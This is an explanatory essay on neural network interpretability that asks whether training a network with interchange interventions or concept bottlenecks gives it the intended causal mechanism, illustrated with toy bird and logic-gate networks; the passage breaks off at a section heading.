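# Does training a network to respond to interventions show that it has the intended mechanism?

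## Interventions inside a network, and training for them

Training adjusts a neural network's weights until its outputs are correct, but does not specify how the network computes them. A doctor or an engineer may want the network to reach its answer by a particular method that people can follow and correct, such as first settling a few specified facts and then combining them by a given rule. Researchers have tried to produce such networks by training them so that changing an internal value changes the output as the intended method requires. The two main approaches are interchange intervention training and the concept bottleneck model. For both, it is an open question whether a network that succeeds at this training uses the intended method or only responds correctly to the changes it encountered in training.

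The running example is a toy network that names a bird's species from a photograph. It chooses among four species that differ in wing colour and beak shape: species A has black wings and a long beak, B has black wings and a short beak, C has brown wings and a long beak, and D has brown wings and a short beak. The designers want the network to find the wing colour and the beak shape, then work out the species from those two features alone. A network trained only on photographs and species names might learn to do this. But if species A always perches on rocks, the network might instead recognise A by the rocks and be right just as often.

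### Activations, causal models and interventions

When the network processes a photograph, each neuron computes a number, called its activation, from the numbers it receives. Activations differ from photograph to photograph, while the weights stay the same once training ends.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) formally defines a causal model as a set of variables, a range of possible values for each, and an equation for each variable that fixes its value given the rest. The bird guide needs three variables besides the photograph. Wing colour W and beak shape B each depend on the photograph, and species S depends on W and B through the four-line table above. The model has no arrow directly from the photograph to the species, so the rocks can affect the species only through W or B.

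A network fits the same definition but has far more variables. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a small example with an input X, a first layer H₁ = f₁(X), a second layer H₂ = f₂(H₁) and an output Y = f₃(H₂). The activations are the variables and the layers are the equations, so the same operation applies to both the network and the field guide.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value instead of the one its equation would give, then runs the rest of the computation from there. In the causal model, setting W to brown for a photograph of species A changes S to C. The same can be done to a network's hidden units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives an example with two hidden units and an output that counts as "true" when it is above zero. On the input (0, 1), the units are −0.34 and 0.94 and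 the output is −1.2, which is false. Overwriting the first unit with 1.34, with the input unchanged, raises the output to 0.48, which is true.

All of these interventions are made on the network. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) says explicitly that its interventions change the model's predicted value of a concept, and that this shows how the model's answer depends on its own prediction. They don't show what would follow from dyeing the bird's wings.

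### Swapping a value from one run into another

To compare the network with the field guide, we have to specify which part of the network is supposed to represent wing colour. The part that represents a variable of the causal model is called that variable's site, and the full assignment of variables to sites is called the alignment. A site can be a group of neurons. It can also be a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons, because individual neurons often play a part in several concepts, as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes.

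An alignment can be quite arbitrary before training. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a network that reads a command and plans a path to an object on a grid. They split a vector of 75 activations, computed at the noun, into three blocks of 25 and assigned the blocks to the object's size, colour and shape. Nothing singled those blocks out beforehand, so training had to make them fit their assigned properties.

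There remains the problem of what to write into a site. Nobody knows which 25 numbers mean "brown". The interchange intervention, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *pyvene*, note also goes by the name of activation patching, gets around this by letting the network supply the numbers:

1. Run the network on one photograph, the source, and record the activations at the wing-colour site.
2. Run it on a second photograph, the base, and overwrite that site with the recorded activations.
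3. Let the computation finish and read off the species.

We then make the same intervention on the causal model and compare its output with the network's. Suppose the base is an A (black wings, long beak) and the source is a D (brown wings, short beak). With W taken from the source and B from the base, the causal model gives brown wings and a long beak, which is species C. Neither photograph shows a C, so a network that answers C has not simply copied the answer for either one.

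Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network and the causal model agree. In principle it covers every ordered pair of inputs, but researchers sample pairs in practice because 10,000 photographs already make 100 million pairs for each site. If the two agree after every swap, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that matching interventions on the two have matching effects.

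This score can differ from ordinary accuracy even in a tiny network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues built one that computes the logical "and" of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its first hidden unit computes 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂, its second computes 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂, and the output is true when their sum is more than 1. The network is right on all four possible inputs, since (1, 1) gives 1.05 and no other input gives more than 0.55. The causal model has one variable that copies x₁, aligned with the first unit, and another that copies x₂, aligned with the second. If the base input is (1, 1) and the source is (1, 0), swapping the first unit should leave the output true, because x₁ is 1 in both. But the first unit also depends slightly on x₂, so the swap lowers its value from 0.50 to 0.45. The sum falls to exactly 1.00, and the output becomes false. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail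 for similar reasons, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25%, while ordinary accuracy is 100%.

Interchange intervention training, or IIT, uses the test as a training signal. Researchers fix the causal model and the alignment in advance, then adjust the weights so that the network's outputs under swaps match the causal model's.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model is built from two parts connected in sequence. An encoder g takes the photograph x and outputs one value for each human-named concept, and a predictor f takes those values and outputs the label, so the prediction is f(g(x)). In the toy case, g outputs one value for black wings and one for a long beak, and f predicts the species from these two values. In the model's plain form, f has no other access to the photograph.

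Training needs photographs that people have annotated with concepts as well as species. The concept loss measures how far g's outputs are from the concept annotations, and the task loss measures how far the predicted species is from the true one. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining them:

- In independent training, g learns concepts from photographs and f learns species from the true concept annotations. The two parts meet only after training.
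- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predicted concepts, mistakes included.
- In joint training, both learn at once, on the task loss plus the concept loss times a weight λ. A small λ lets g bend the concepts to get the species right.

Their bird data had 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes for features such as wing colour and beak shape. The independent and sequential models got the species wrong about 24% of the time and the joint model about 20%, compared with 17.5% for a standard network with no concept training. Concept error was around 3% in all three. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) says that independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning but leaves f to work with noisy predictions of a kind it never saw in training, a mismatch that sequential training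 removes.

A concept intervention replaces a predicted concept value with a chosen one, usually the true one, before f predicts the label. If g gives black wings a probability of 0.2 and a birdwatcher can see that the wings are black, she replaces the 0.2 with 1 and reruns f. On a second task, grading arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3, Koh and colleagues cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 by supplying the true values of two of the ten concepts. A model's intervenability is how well its predictions respond to such corrections. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) treats intervenability as an operational test of whether a model uses its concepts correctly when it predicts.

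### Where the two methods differ

IIT sets a site to a value that the network computed on another input, whereas a person chooses the value to put into a bottleneck and so needs to know the scale. In the sequential and joint bird models, f receives raw scores that can take any size, so the person can't simply enter "true". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the scores seen in training for a concept that is present and the 5th for one that is absent, a choice they call ad hoc. They suspect this choice partly explains why corrections helped those models less than the independent one.

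IIT and bottlenecks also differ in what the researcher supplies. In IIT, the researcher supplies the whole causal model, including the rule that leads from wing colour and beak shape to species. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) describes this structure as something the researcher provides and the method then imposes. A bottleneck's designer names the concepts and fixes how the parts connect, but f learns its own rule from data. Only IIT trains on interventions themselves. The closest equivalent in a bottleneck is independent training, where f learns from exactly the true values that a person would later write in. In the other two training orders, f trains only on g's outputs and first receives a hand-set value when someone makes a correction.

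Concept-first classifiers go back at least to 2009, when Kumar and colleagues built one for faces and Lampert and colleagues built one for animals. Networks that went straight from pixels to labels soon beat them on accuracy. Koh and colleagues revived the design in 2020 with modern networks and presented the ability to edit concepts as its main advantage. In 2021 Geiger and colleagues used interchange interventions to study networks that had already finished training. They stated a causal model, searched for an alignment between it and the network, and tested that alignment with swaps. The search was the hard part, because the number of possible alignments is what a later post from the Stanford AI Lab calls astronomically large. IIT, in 2022, instead chose the alignment first and trained the network to fit it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026)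 discusses both lines of work under concept-based approaches, and counts such approaches as evidence about mechanism only when interventions support them.

### Why reading a concept off the network is not enough

Checking whether the network encodes wing colour at all takes less work than intervening. Researchers can do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property off a network's activations. If the probe can tell black wings from brown using a middle layer's activations, that layer holds the information, but later parts of the network may not use it.

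Geiger and colleagues' 2021 paper proves by example that a probe can read a value from a unit that has no effect on the output. A network adds three numbers i, j and k. One hidden unit holds i + j, another holds k, and a third holds i + j + k. The output copies the third unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. A probe reads i + j from the first unit without error, but setting that unit to any other value leaves the output unchanged.

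Real networks show the same gap. In BERT, a language model that the same researchers had trained to judge how two sentences relate, probes found the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location tested, while swaps had the right effect at only a few. Wu and colleagues looked for where Pythia-6.9B, a larger language model, holds the gender it uses to choose "he" or "she". Probes scored 100% at almost every layer and word position, but trained interventions again picked out far fewer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found errors in both directions in an image network that counts objects. In the middle layers, swapping the patches containing objects changed the network's answer, even though a probe read the count from them poorly. In the last layers, the probe was over 90% accurate, but the swaps no longer changed the answer.

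Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether a probe that reads truthfulness from the language model Gemma-2-9B relies on features the model itself uses. They split the model's activations into separate features and removed some of them. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped between 13% and 27% of true-or-false answers. Removing an equal number that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The probe was therefore partly reading features the model used, but the probe's weights did not show which ones.

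One could train the bird network with separate outputs for concepts and species and get excellent wing-colour predictions. Koh and colleagues point out that editing a concept in such a network does not change the species label.

### Four questions in one

Suppose the bird network does better than that, and setting its wing-colour site, by a swap or by hand, changes the species it predicts in line with the field guide. Whether the network now "uses wing colour and beak shape" is four separate questions, which need different evidence.

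Interchange intervention accuracy and intervenability both measure whether the output responds as specified when someone sets the site. Wiring alone does not guarantee that it will. For example, one of Koh and colleagues' x-ray models, trained jointly with a very small λ, got slightly worse when they gave it the true concepts.

The network may not use that site on ordinary inputs. For example, a bird network could identify the species from the overall look of the photograph, and use the wing-colour site only when it conflicts with the rest of the picture. Since swaps create such conflicts and untouched photographs don't, the network would pass the swaps but ignore the site in ordinary use.

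A network might use the intervention site and also work out wing colour a second time elsewhere. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis can find a real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. In a bottleneck model, this can happen when designers add a direct connection from photograph to label, as they sometimes do when the concepts alone don't settle the species. Koh and colleagues note that one can then no longer cleanly change a single concept, since the extra connection may be working out that concept too.

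A network that matches the intended mechanism on the inputs and interventions used in training may not match it on others. In the 2022 paper, Geiger and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained image network on a puzzle in which one handwritten digit points to another. The network agreed with their causal model on 88.8% of swaps between training images, but on 20.6% of swaps between test images with digit arrangements left out of training. The same doubt applies to new interventions. For example, a bird network trained only with swaps of wing colour may not give the right species when wing colour and beak shape change together.

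## The view that passing the interventions is having the mechanism

Some researchers hold that a network which responds correctly to every swap has the intended mechanism, because having a mechanism means responding that way. They argue that having a causal structure means satisfying certain counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen if someone intervened, and that IIT trains a network to satisfy exactly those counterfactuals. If both claims are right, then once the training loss reaches zero, the chosen causal model is a causal abstraction of the network, and there is no further fact about the mechanism to find at that level of description. In the 2022 paper that introduced IIT, Geiger and colleagues write that causal abstraction analysis is a way to determine how a network "does, in fact, achieve its behavior", rather than a story about how it might reason.

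### Causes as handles

The first premise comes from manipulability theories of causation in philosophy, which treat causes as "handles or devices for manipulating effects" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causation and Manipulability*, 2001). A falling barometer comes before a storm but does not cause it, since nobody could prevent the storm by pushing the needle back up. A later edition of the entry covers two modern versions, by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward, both based on the idea of an intervention. Overwriting a site and letting the rest of the network run closely matches Pearl's formal operation of setting a variable.

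*What Is a Mechanism?* (Woodward, 2002) extends the idea from single causes to whole mechanisms. It describes a mechanism as consisting of parts. Each part follows a regularity that continues to hold under intervention, and each part's behaviour could in principle be changed without changing the others. Woodward holds that counterfactuals capture both features. In the bird network, for example, setting the wing-colour site to its value for brown would make the network classify a given photograph of species A as species C, and would leave the beak site unchanged.

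The philosopher Carl Craver has a related test for whether something is a working component of a mechanism. According to *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, the test requires that changing the part changes what the whole does, and that changing what the whole does changes the part. Baumgartner and Casini objected in 2017 that nobody can manipulate a whole independently of its parts. A swap avoids that objection and comes close to testing both directions. The experimenter changes the site by varying the source photograph, which lies outside the network, and the changed site then has to change the answer.

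Interventionists can also reply to the worry that a network might pass the swaps but ignore the site on untouched photographs. Suppose that on every ordinary photograph, a different value at the site would have changed the species the network names in the way the field guide requires. Interventionists then count the site as a cause of the network's answer even if nobody ever changes the value, just as a light switch is part of why a light is on even if nobody touches it all evening.

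### The loss and the guarantee

For the second premise, write C(b, s) for the causal model's output on base b when a variable V takes the value it has on source s. Write N(b, s) for the network's raw output on base b when V's site takes the activations it has on source s. IIT adjusts the network's weights to lower the sum

L = Σ ℓ( C(b, s), N(b, s) ), over all pairs of inputs b and s,

where ℓ is a penalty for disagreement, usually cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. If the causal model has several intermediate variables, each contributes a sum of its own. Interchange intervention accuracy covers the same pairs but counts agreements:

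accuracy = (1/n²) Σ 1[ C(b, s) = κ(N(b, s)) ].

Here n is the number of possible inputs, κ turns the network's raw output into a label (typically the one with the highest score), and 1[…] equals 1 when the equation inside it holds and 0 when it doesn't. Geiger and colleagues prove that zero loss implies causal abstraction, so that this equation holds for every b and s. The proof requires that ℓ is never negative and is zero only when the two labels agree. If the sum L is zero, then ℓ must be zero for every pair, because no term can be negative, and so the labels agree for every pair.

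The sum also includes pairs in which the source and the base are the same input. For these pairs, the swap replaces the activations at the site with identical ones, so the network's output doesn't change. Zero loss therefore implies that the network labels every ordinary input correctly, and the counterfactual test includes the usual accuracy test as a special case.

The proof is short because the assumption is strong. "Every pair" means every pair of possible inputs, and nobody trains on all of those. On a task of judging how two sentences relate, Geiger and colleagues had 500,000 training examples, which make 250 billion ordered pairs. They sampled 50,000 bases with 20 sources each, for a total of a million pairs, or about four of every million available. They also tried to choose half of the sources so that the swap would matter, and on another task they found that how they formed the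 pairs affected performance. A loss of zero on such a sample proves agreement only on the sampled pairs, and extending that result to the rest takes evidence that the theorem doesn't provide.

The 2022 loss changes one variable at a time, so zero loss for wing colour and for beak shape does not show that the network handles swaps that change both. The loss also tests only site values that the network computes on some input. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, call the relation based on such values an interchange abstraction. They rank it as weaker than the standard notion, constructive abstraction, which they define as requiring agreement for any value that someone could write into the site.

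### One update, step by step

A single training step on a base and a source goes as follows:

1. Make the swap on the causal model and take its output as the target.
2. Make the same swap on the network, keeping a record of how the weights produced the activations in both runs, and compare the output with the target.
3. Work backwards from the error to find how a change in each weight would reduce it. At the site the calculation splits. The part of the error that passed through the swapped activations goes back into the source run, and the rest goes back into the base run.
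4. Change the weights accordingly. In most networks the layers below the site process both inputs with the same weights, so those weights receive two corrections.

Suppose the base is species A, the source is species D and the target is C, but the bird network outputs A. The correction through the source run pushes the network to encode D's brown wings more clearly at the site. The correction through the base run pushes it to keep the long beak and to weaken any other route by which the base's black wings reach the output. This second effect matters to the case for this view because IIT penalises such a bypass whenever it makes the network get a sampled swap wrong.

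The tiny AND network has two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, and answers true when its score, h₁ + h₂ − 1, is above zero. In one of the six swaps it fails, the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 0), and the first unit is swapped. The causal model takes x₁ = 1 from the source and x₂ = 1 from the base, so the target is true. The network takes h₁ = 0.45 from the source and h₂ = 0.50 from the base, so its score is −0.05 and it answers false.

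With a logistic loss (cross-entropy for a yes-or-no answer), that score gives a probability of 0.4875 for "true", which is 0.5125 short of 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, the bias rises by 0.05125, from −1 to −0.9488. Each output weight rises by 0.05125 times the activation it multiplied, so the two weights go from 1 to 1.0231 and 1.0256. The first unit's value came from the source (1, 0), so only its weight on x₁ rises, from 0.45 to 0.5012. The second unit's value came from the base (0, 1), so only its weight on x₂ rises, from 0.50 to 0.5512. Geiger and colleagues report these weights after one update. The update includes corrections through both runs, but it corrects no weight twice because the two units share no weights.

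The causal model's answer is true for four of the sixteen swaps of the first unit. The network's scores on those four changed like this:

| Base | Source | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.05 | 0.232 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.00 | 0.181 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.00 | 0.180 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | −0.05 | 0.129 |

Before the update, only the first row was above zero, so three swaps failed. Swaps of the second unit produce the same scores with base and source exchanged, so three more failed there. After the update, all four rows are positive. On the swaps where the answer should be false, the highest score rose from −0.40 to about −0.28, which is still negative. The network now passes all 32 swaps and still labels the four ordinary inputs correctly.

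The loss has not reached zero, however. For the pair used in the update, it fell only from 0.718 to 0.631. A logistic loss can't reach zero while the scores are finite, so the theorem's condition, taken literally, never holds for it. This matters little, because a wrong yes-or-no answer adds at least 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) to the loss. If the total over all pairs is below that figure, every answer is right. The AND network passes every swap even with a much larger total.

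### The labels match and the scores do not

The update fixed the failures without removing their cause. The first unit is supposed to depend on x₁ alone, but its weight on x₂ was 0.05 both before and after the update. Training raised the other numbers until the unit's dependence on x₂ no longer changed any answer.

The source's x₂ still affects the network's output. With the base (1, 1), the sources (1, 1) and (1, 0) agree on x₁, so the causal model treats the two swaps as identical. But the network's first unit is 0.5512 in one case and 0.5012 in the other, and the scores are about 0.232 and 0.181, or 55.8% and 54.5% as probabilities of "true". The causal model is therefore an exact abstraction of the network's labels but not of its scores, which matters to anyone who relies on the network's confidence as well as its answer.

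Holders of the view do not regard this as a defect, because an abstraction is supposed to discard detail. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) divide the move from a network to a simpler causal model into dropping some variables, merging groups of variables into one, and merging values. In the AND network, the activations 0.5512 and 0.5012 merge into the value 1, while 0.05 and 0 merge into the value 0. They defend such merging with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Naming crimson as the cause would be misleading, since the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. By that standard, "x₁ is true" explains why the network answers "true" better than "the first unit is 0.5012" does. The defence works as long as the merged values lead to the same result, which depends on whether "result"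 means the label or the score.

### Exact abstraction

The 2025 paper also gives the general definition of which the IIT guarantee is one case. Let L be the low-level model (here the network) and H the high-level one (the causal model). Let τ translate a full state of L into a state of H, and let ω translate interventions on L into interventions on H. Then H is an exact transformation of L when

τ( Solve(Lᵢ) ) = Solve( H_ω(i) )

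for every intervention i that ω translates, where Solve gives the state that a model settles into. There are two ways to reach a high-level state. One can intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result, or one can translate the intervention first and run the causal model. The equation requires both to end in the same place.

A constructive abstraction is an exact transformation whose translation comes from sorting the network's neurons into separate groups, one for each variable of the causal model, plus a leftover group that corresponds to no variable. (Strict IIT, a later variant, also trains on the leftover group.) To decide which activations stand for a value such as "brown", researchers run the network on each input and let the activations at the site stand for the variable's value in the causal model on that input. The abstraction fails if two inputs produce the same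 activations at the site but the variable has different values for them in the causal model.

When the inputs are few enough, researchers can check every combination of base and source inputs. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand for a puzzle with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is true if both pairs match or neither does. The causal model has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for the second. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, which gives 6,561 ways to combine a base with one source and 531,441 ways to combine a base with two sources, one for each variable. They used code to confirm that the equation holds in every case.

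The same paper distinguishes this kind of evidence from evidence of control. Adding a chosen vector to a network's activations can steer its output even at neurons whose activations are the same for every input, where an interchange intervention would change nothing. Geiger and colleagues conclude that an analysis without interchange interventions may show how to control a network's reasoning but will not show how the network reasons. If they are right, a concept intervention in a bottleneck model supports a claim about mechanism only to the extent that the encoder would itself produce the value a person writes in.

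### When accuracy is below 100%

Trained networks of any size almost never pass every swap, so holders of this view treat their claim as a matter of degree. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the higher the accuracy, the more justified people are in reasoning about the causal model instead of the network. In their digit-pointing experiment, they called the causal model a near-perfect abstraction of a network that scored 96.64% on test images.

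The 2025 theory formalises this as approximate abstraction. It requires three choices: how to measure the similarity between the translated network state and the causal model's state, how much each intervention counts, and how to summarise the similarities in one number. Interchange intervention accuracy gives each swap a 1 or 0 based on its output label, then averages these scores. Other choices are just as legitimate. For example, Beckers and colleagues earlier proposed using the largest discrepancy instead of the average.

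The choices greatly affect the score, even for the AND network before its update. Over all 32 swaps, it scores 81.25%. Eight of those use the same input as source and base, so they only repeat the ordinary accuracy test. Without them, the score is 18 out of 24, or 75%. Only eight swaps should change the network's original answer on the base input, and it passes four of those, or 50%. If it is judged by its worst case, it fails. A reported accuracy therefore means little unless the reader knows which swaps it includes. Geiger and colleagues accept that the right measure depends on the situation, and note that safety may require a perfectly faithful account for some kinds of input but not others.

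Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that a network that gets some swaps wrong does not, strictly speaking, implement the intended causal model. It implements a messier one that includes the errors. But the simpler, intended model may still explain more, and it lets us describe the errors as errors. If a black wing in bright sun puts the wing-colour site into its usual state for brown, it is natural to say that the site misrepresents the wing and that this is why the network got the species wrong. We can't say this under the messier model, because it contains a variable that is supposed to respond to bright sun in this way. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that, on many philosophical accounts, something counts as a representation only if it can misrepresent.

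This is a reasonable way to describe a network that is nearly right, but it relies on a standard beyond the swap results. To choose the simpler model over the more accurate one, we have to appeal to simplicity or to the network's purpose, and the original argument did not need either.

### How far the holders take the conclusion

The view faces a triviality objection. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued decades ago that if any mapping between a physical system and a computation is allowed, almost any system implements almost any computation. Requiring the mapping to respect interventions was supposed to prevent this, but Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that it does not if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. With such mappings, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of the network under mild conditions, including that the network solves the task and is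 large enough.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep their definition. They argue that even a contorted mapping gives someone full control over the network in the causal model's terms, and that interventionists require a causal explanation to provide such control. The theorem is less of a problem for IIT than for methods that search a finished network for a mapping, because researchers using IIT fix the sites in advance as plain blocks of neurons and can't change the mapping when a swap fails.

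Geiger and colleagues give up the idea that implementation is always a good explanation. People usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after further training, not just how it handles a fixed list of inputs. Geiger and colleagues write that implementation "is not enough" for this. Their example is a child who can tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether the two pairs are alike in that respect. If the child really compares the pairs in this way, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, they would conclude that the child's internal state never represented sameness in general, but at best sameness within some limited domain.

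Likewise, if the bird network passes every swap among photographs taken at one marsh, people who hold this view would say it has the field guide's structure for those photographs. Whether it has that structure for birds photographed in a forest depends on whether it represents their wings and beaks with the same states at the same sites.

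## The view that passing shows only a fit to the interventions tested

Sceptics think a perfect record of swaps, even on photographs from the one marsh, shows only that the network's outputs matched the causal model's on the swaps that researchers ran. They want further evidence before calling that a mechanism. They argue that any finite set of tests is compatible with many mechanisms, and that training on the tests favours whatever passes them, whether or not it is the intended mechanism. They conclude that a pass is weaker evidence when the network was trained on the test.

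### Many mechanisms fit the same results

The bird network has four species, so there are 16 combinations of base and source species, and swapping either the wing-colour site or the beak site gives 32 kinds of swap. Suppose the network passes 30 kinds and nobody tests the other two. In each untested kind, the network could output any of the four species, so 16 patterns of behaviour fit the results, only one of which matches the field guide. Real tests leave far more patterns possible. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) accordingly treats high interchange intervention accuracy as support for an alignment on the pairs tested, not as proof of an exact abstraction.

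The 16 patterns are not equally likely. A network that handles 30 kinds of swap correctly will probably handle the next one too, and random sampling lets researchers estimate how likely that is. But the premise does not depend on gaps in the testing, because even the results of a complete set of swaps can be consistent with several mechanisms.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed this with a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They took two ways of building XOR from simpler logic gates and looked for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps of each. They found 159 such alignments with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each way of building XOR. They also found 85 parts of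 the network that compute XOR on their own, each of which could be interpreted, on average, as about 536 different arrangements of logic gates. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so having too few test cases can hardly explain these numbers.

Méloux and colleagues count two alignments as incompatible even if they place the same recipe on different neurons. That seems too strict, since a network may hold the same value in two places. The perfect alignments for two different recipes are harder to dismiss. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700, and fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once did reduce the number of explanations, up to about four gates. IIT also puts extra constraints on the weights and might reduce the number in the same way, but these experiments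 did not include it.

Those who equate passing with having the mechanism can accept all this and say that the network implements both recipes, much as physicists describe the same motion with either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, a comparison that Méloux and colleagues make. But then the swaps don't justify calling the intended causal model *the* mechanism. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that interventions only narrow the explanations down to a group that the available tests can't tell apart. Its example is two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveals no difference, but a magnet does. Similarly, if changing some activations makes a language model refuse requests, the paper would let researchers say that the change causes refusals under the tested conditions, but not that they have found the refusal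 mechanism.

### What training selects for

The IIT loss depends only on outputs, so two networks that give the same outputs on every sampled swap have the same loss, however differently they work inside. For example, after training, the AND network passed every swap even though its first unit still depended slightly on x₂.

A bird network could pass in a similarly unintended way. Suppose only species A perches on rocks at the marsh. The wing-colour site could then take its "black" state whenever the photograph shows rocks, and depend on the wings otherwise. On marsh photographs the site would always hold the right value, so every swap could succeed.

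One reply is that training is more likely to produce some networks than others with the same loss. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks tend to learn compact solutions, and suggestive evidence that networks begin to generalize at about the time that algorithmic structure replaces memorised answers. If the field guide is the most compact way to pass millions of swaps, training may well find it. This is a good reply and probably right in some cases, but it relies on facts about how networks learn and how compact the alternatives are, which the swap results don't provide.

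### How much a pass is worth after training

The third premise is easiest to see with probabilities. How far a pass should raise our confidence in a mechanism depends on two numbers: how often networks with the mechanism pass, and how often networks without it pass. In symbols,

odds after the pass = odds before × P(pass | mechanism) / P(pass | no mechanism).

In a made-up example, a bird network trained only on photographs and species names has a 20% chance of having the field guide's structure. Networks with that structure pass the swap test 95% of the time, and networks without it pass 5% of the time. A pass then raises the chance that this network has the structure from 20% to about 83%.

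Suppose the network was trained on swaps, and that this training lets 60% of the networks without the structure pass as well. A pass then raises our confidence that the network has the structure from the same 20% to only about 28%. Passing is now much weaker evidence because it no longer reliably separates networks with the structure from those without it, just as an exam is a weaker test of students who have practised on its questions.

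But the training may also have made the mechanism more common, which is the purpose of IIT. If 70% of networks have the intended structure after such training, a pass raises the probability that a network has it from 70% to about 79%. That is nearly as high as in the first case, but most of the confidence now comes from a belief about what IIT does to networks, and little comes from the test. The premise therefore implies that a pass is weaker evidence after training, but not that the mechanism is less likely to be present.

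Using this formula requires knowing how often networks without the mechanism pass. Researchers have produced examples of such networks passing alignment searches, which look for a causal model in a finished network.

### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved the theorem behind the triviality objection, which gives the sceptics' worry a mathematical form. An alignment search leaves the network's weights alone and fits an alignment map, which is a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into an equal number of new variables. Researchers swap some of these variables between two runs, apply the map in reverse to get activations back, and let the network finish. Most searches allow only rotations, so that each new variable is a direction in the layer. The theorem covers the case where any reversible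 function will do. For any network and any algorithm for its task, some map then makes the two agree after every swap, given five assumptions:

- One could number the possible inputs one by one, as with texts or digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
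- The network has room for the algorithm. Its neurons can be matched to the algorithm's variables in the order of computation, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly weak. For example, Sutter and colleagues prove that the second holds with probability 1 for transformers, the usual design for language models, when their weights are random and the arithmetic is exact.

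The bird network shows roughly why the theorem is true. Each photograph produces different activations, so a map can turn them into one variable for wing colour and others that identify the exact photograph. Suppose photograph 17 shows a black-winged A, and a swap sets the wing-colour variable to brown. No ordinary photograph produces the combination "brown, photograph 17", so the map can send it back to any unused activations, including some that the network labels C. If the map does the same for every other combination, it contains the field guide's answers, and the network only turns the resulting activations into a label.

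Sutter and colleagues themselves describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. They prove that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. They ran experiments to find out how much of this overfitting happens in practice.

### Untrained networks that pass

One set of experiments used the puzzle with two pairs of shapes and a three-layer network with a hidden size of 16. With rotations, accuracy for the algorithm that first checks each pair fell substantially at the third layer, which suggested that the two intermediate results were easier to find earlier in the network. With flexible non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect at every layer.

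They then tried untrained networks with random weights. With the most complex map, the best of five runs scored over 80% at the first layer. But for an algorithm that copies the first shape and works out the rest in one step, every kind of map scored around 50%, apparently because none was powerful enough. Geiger and colleagues' statement that reversible networks could not learn the maps that the theorem promises is true only of this last algorithm.

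The other set of experiments used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A sentence introduces two people and says one gave something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm has a single inner variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Only the two larger models learned the task, but with a non-linear map, accuracy was 100% for models of every size before any training. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes the network solves the task.

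Training did allow simpler maps to work. The 410-million-parameter model began to get the task right at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, even when the weights were still random. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained. So the simplest map that works seems to reflect something real about the model.

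Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they can't justify it formally, and they note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task. They call the problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores in other ways, but if they allow any map, a pass means nothing. Researchers have no principle for deciding how much complexity to accept in between. Those who used probes had the same argument about how powerful a probe should be, and they never settled it.

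### From fitting the map to fitting the network

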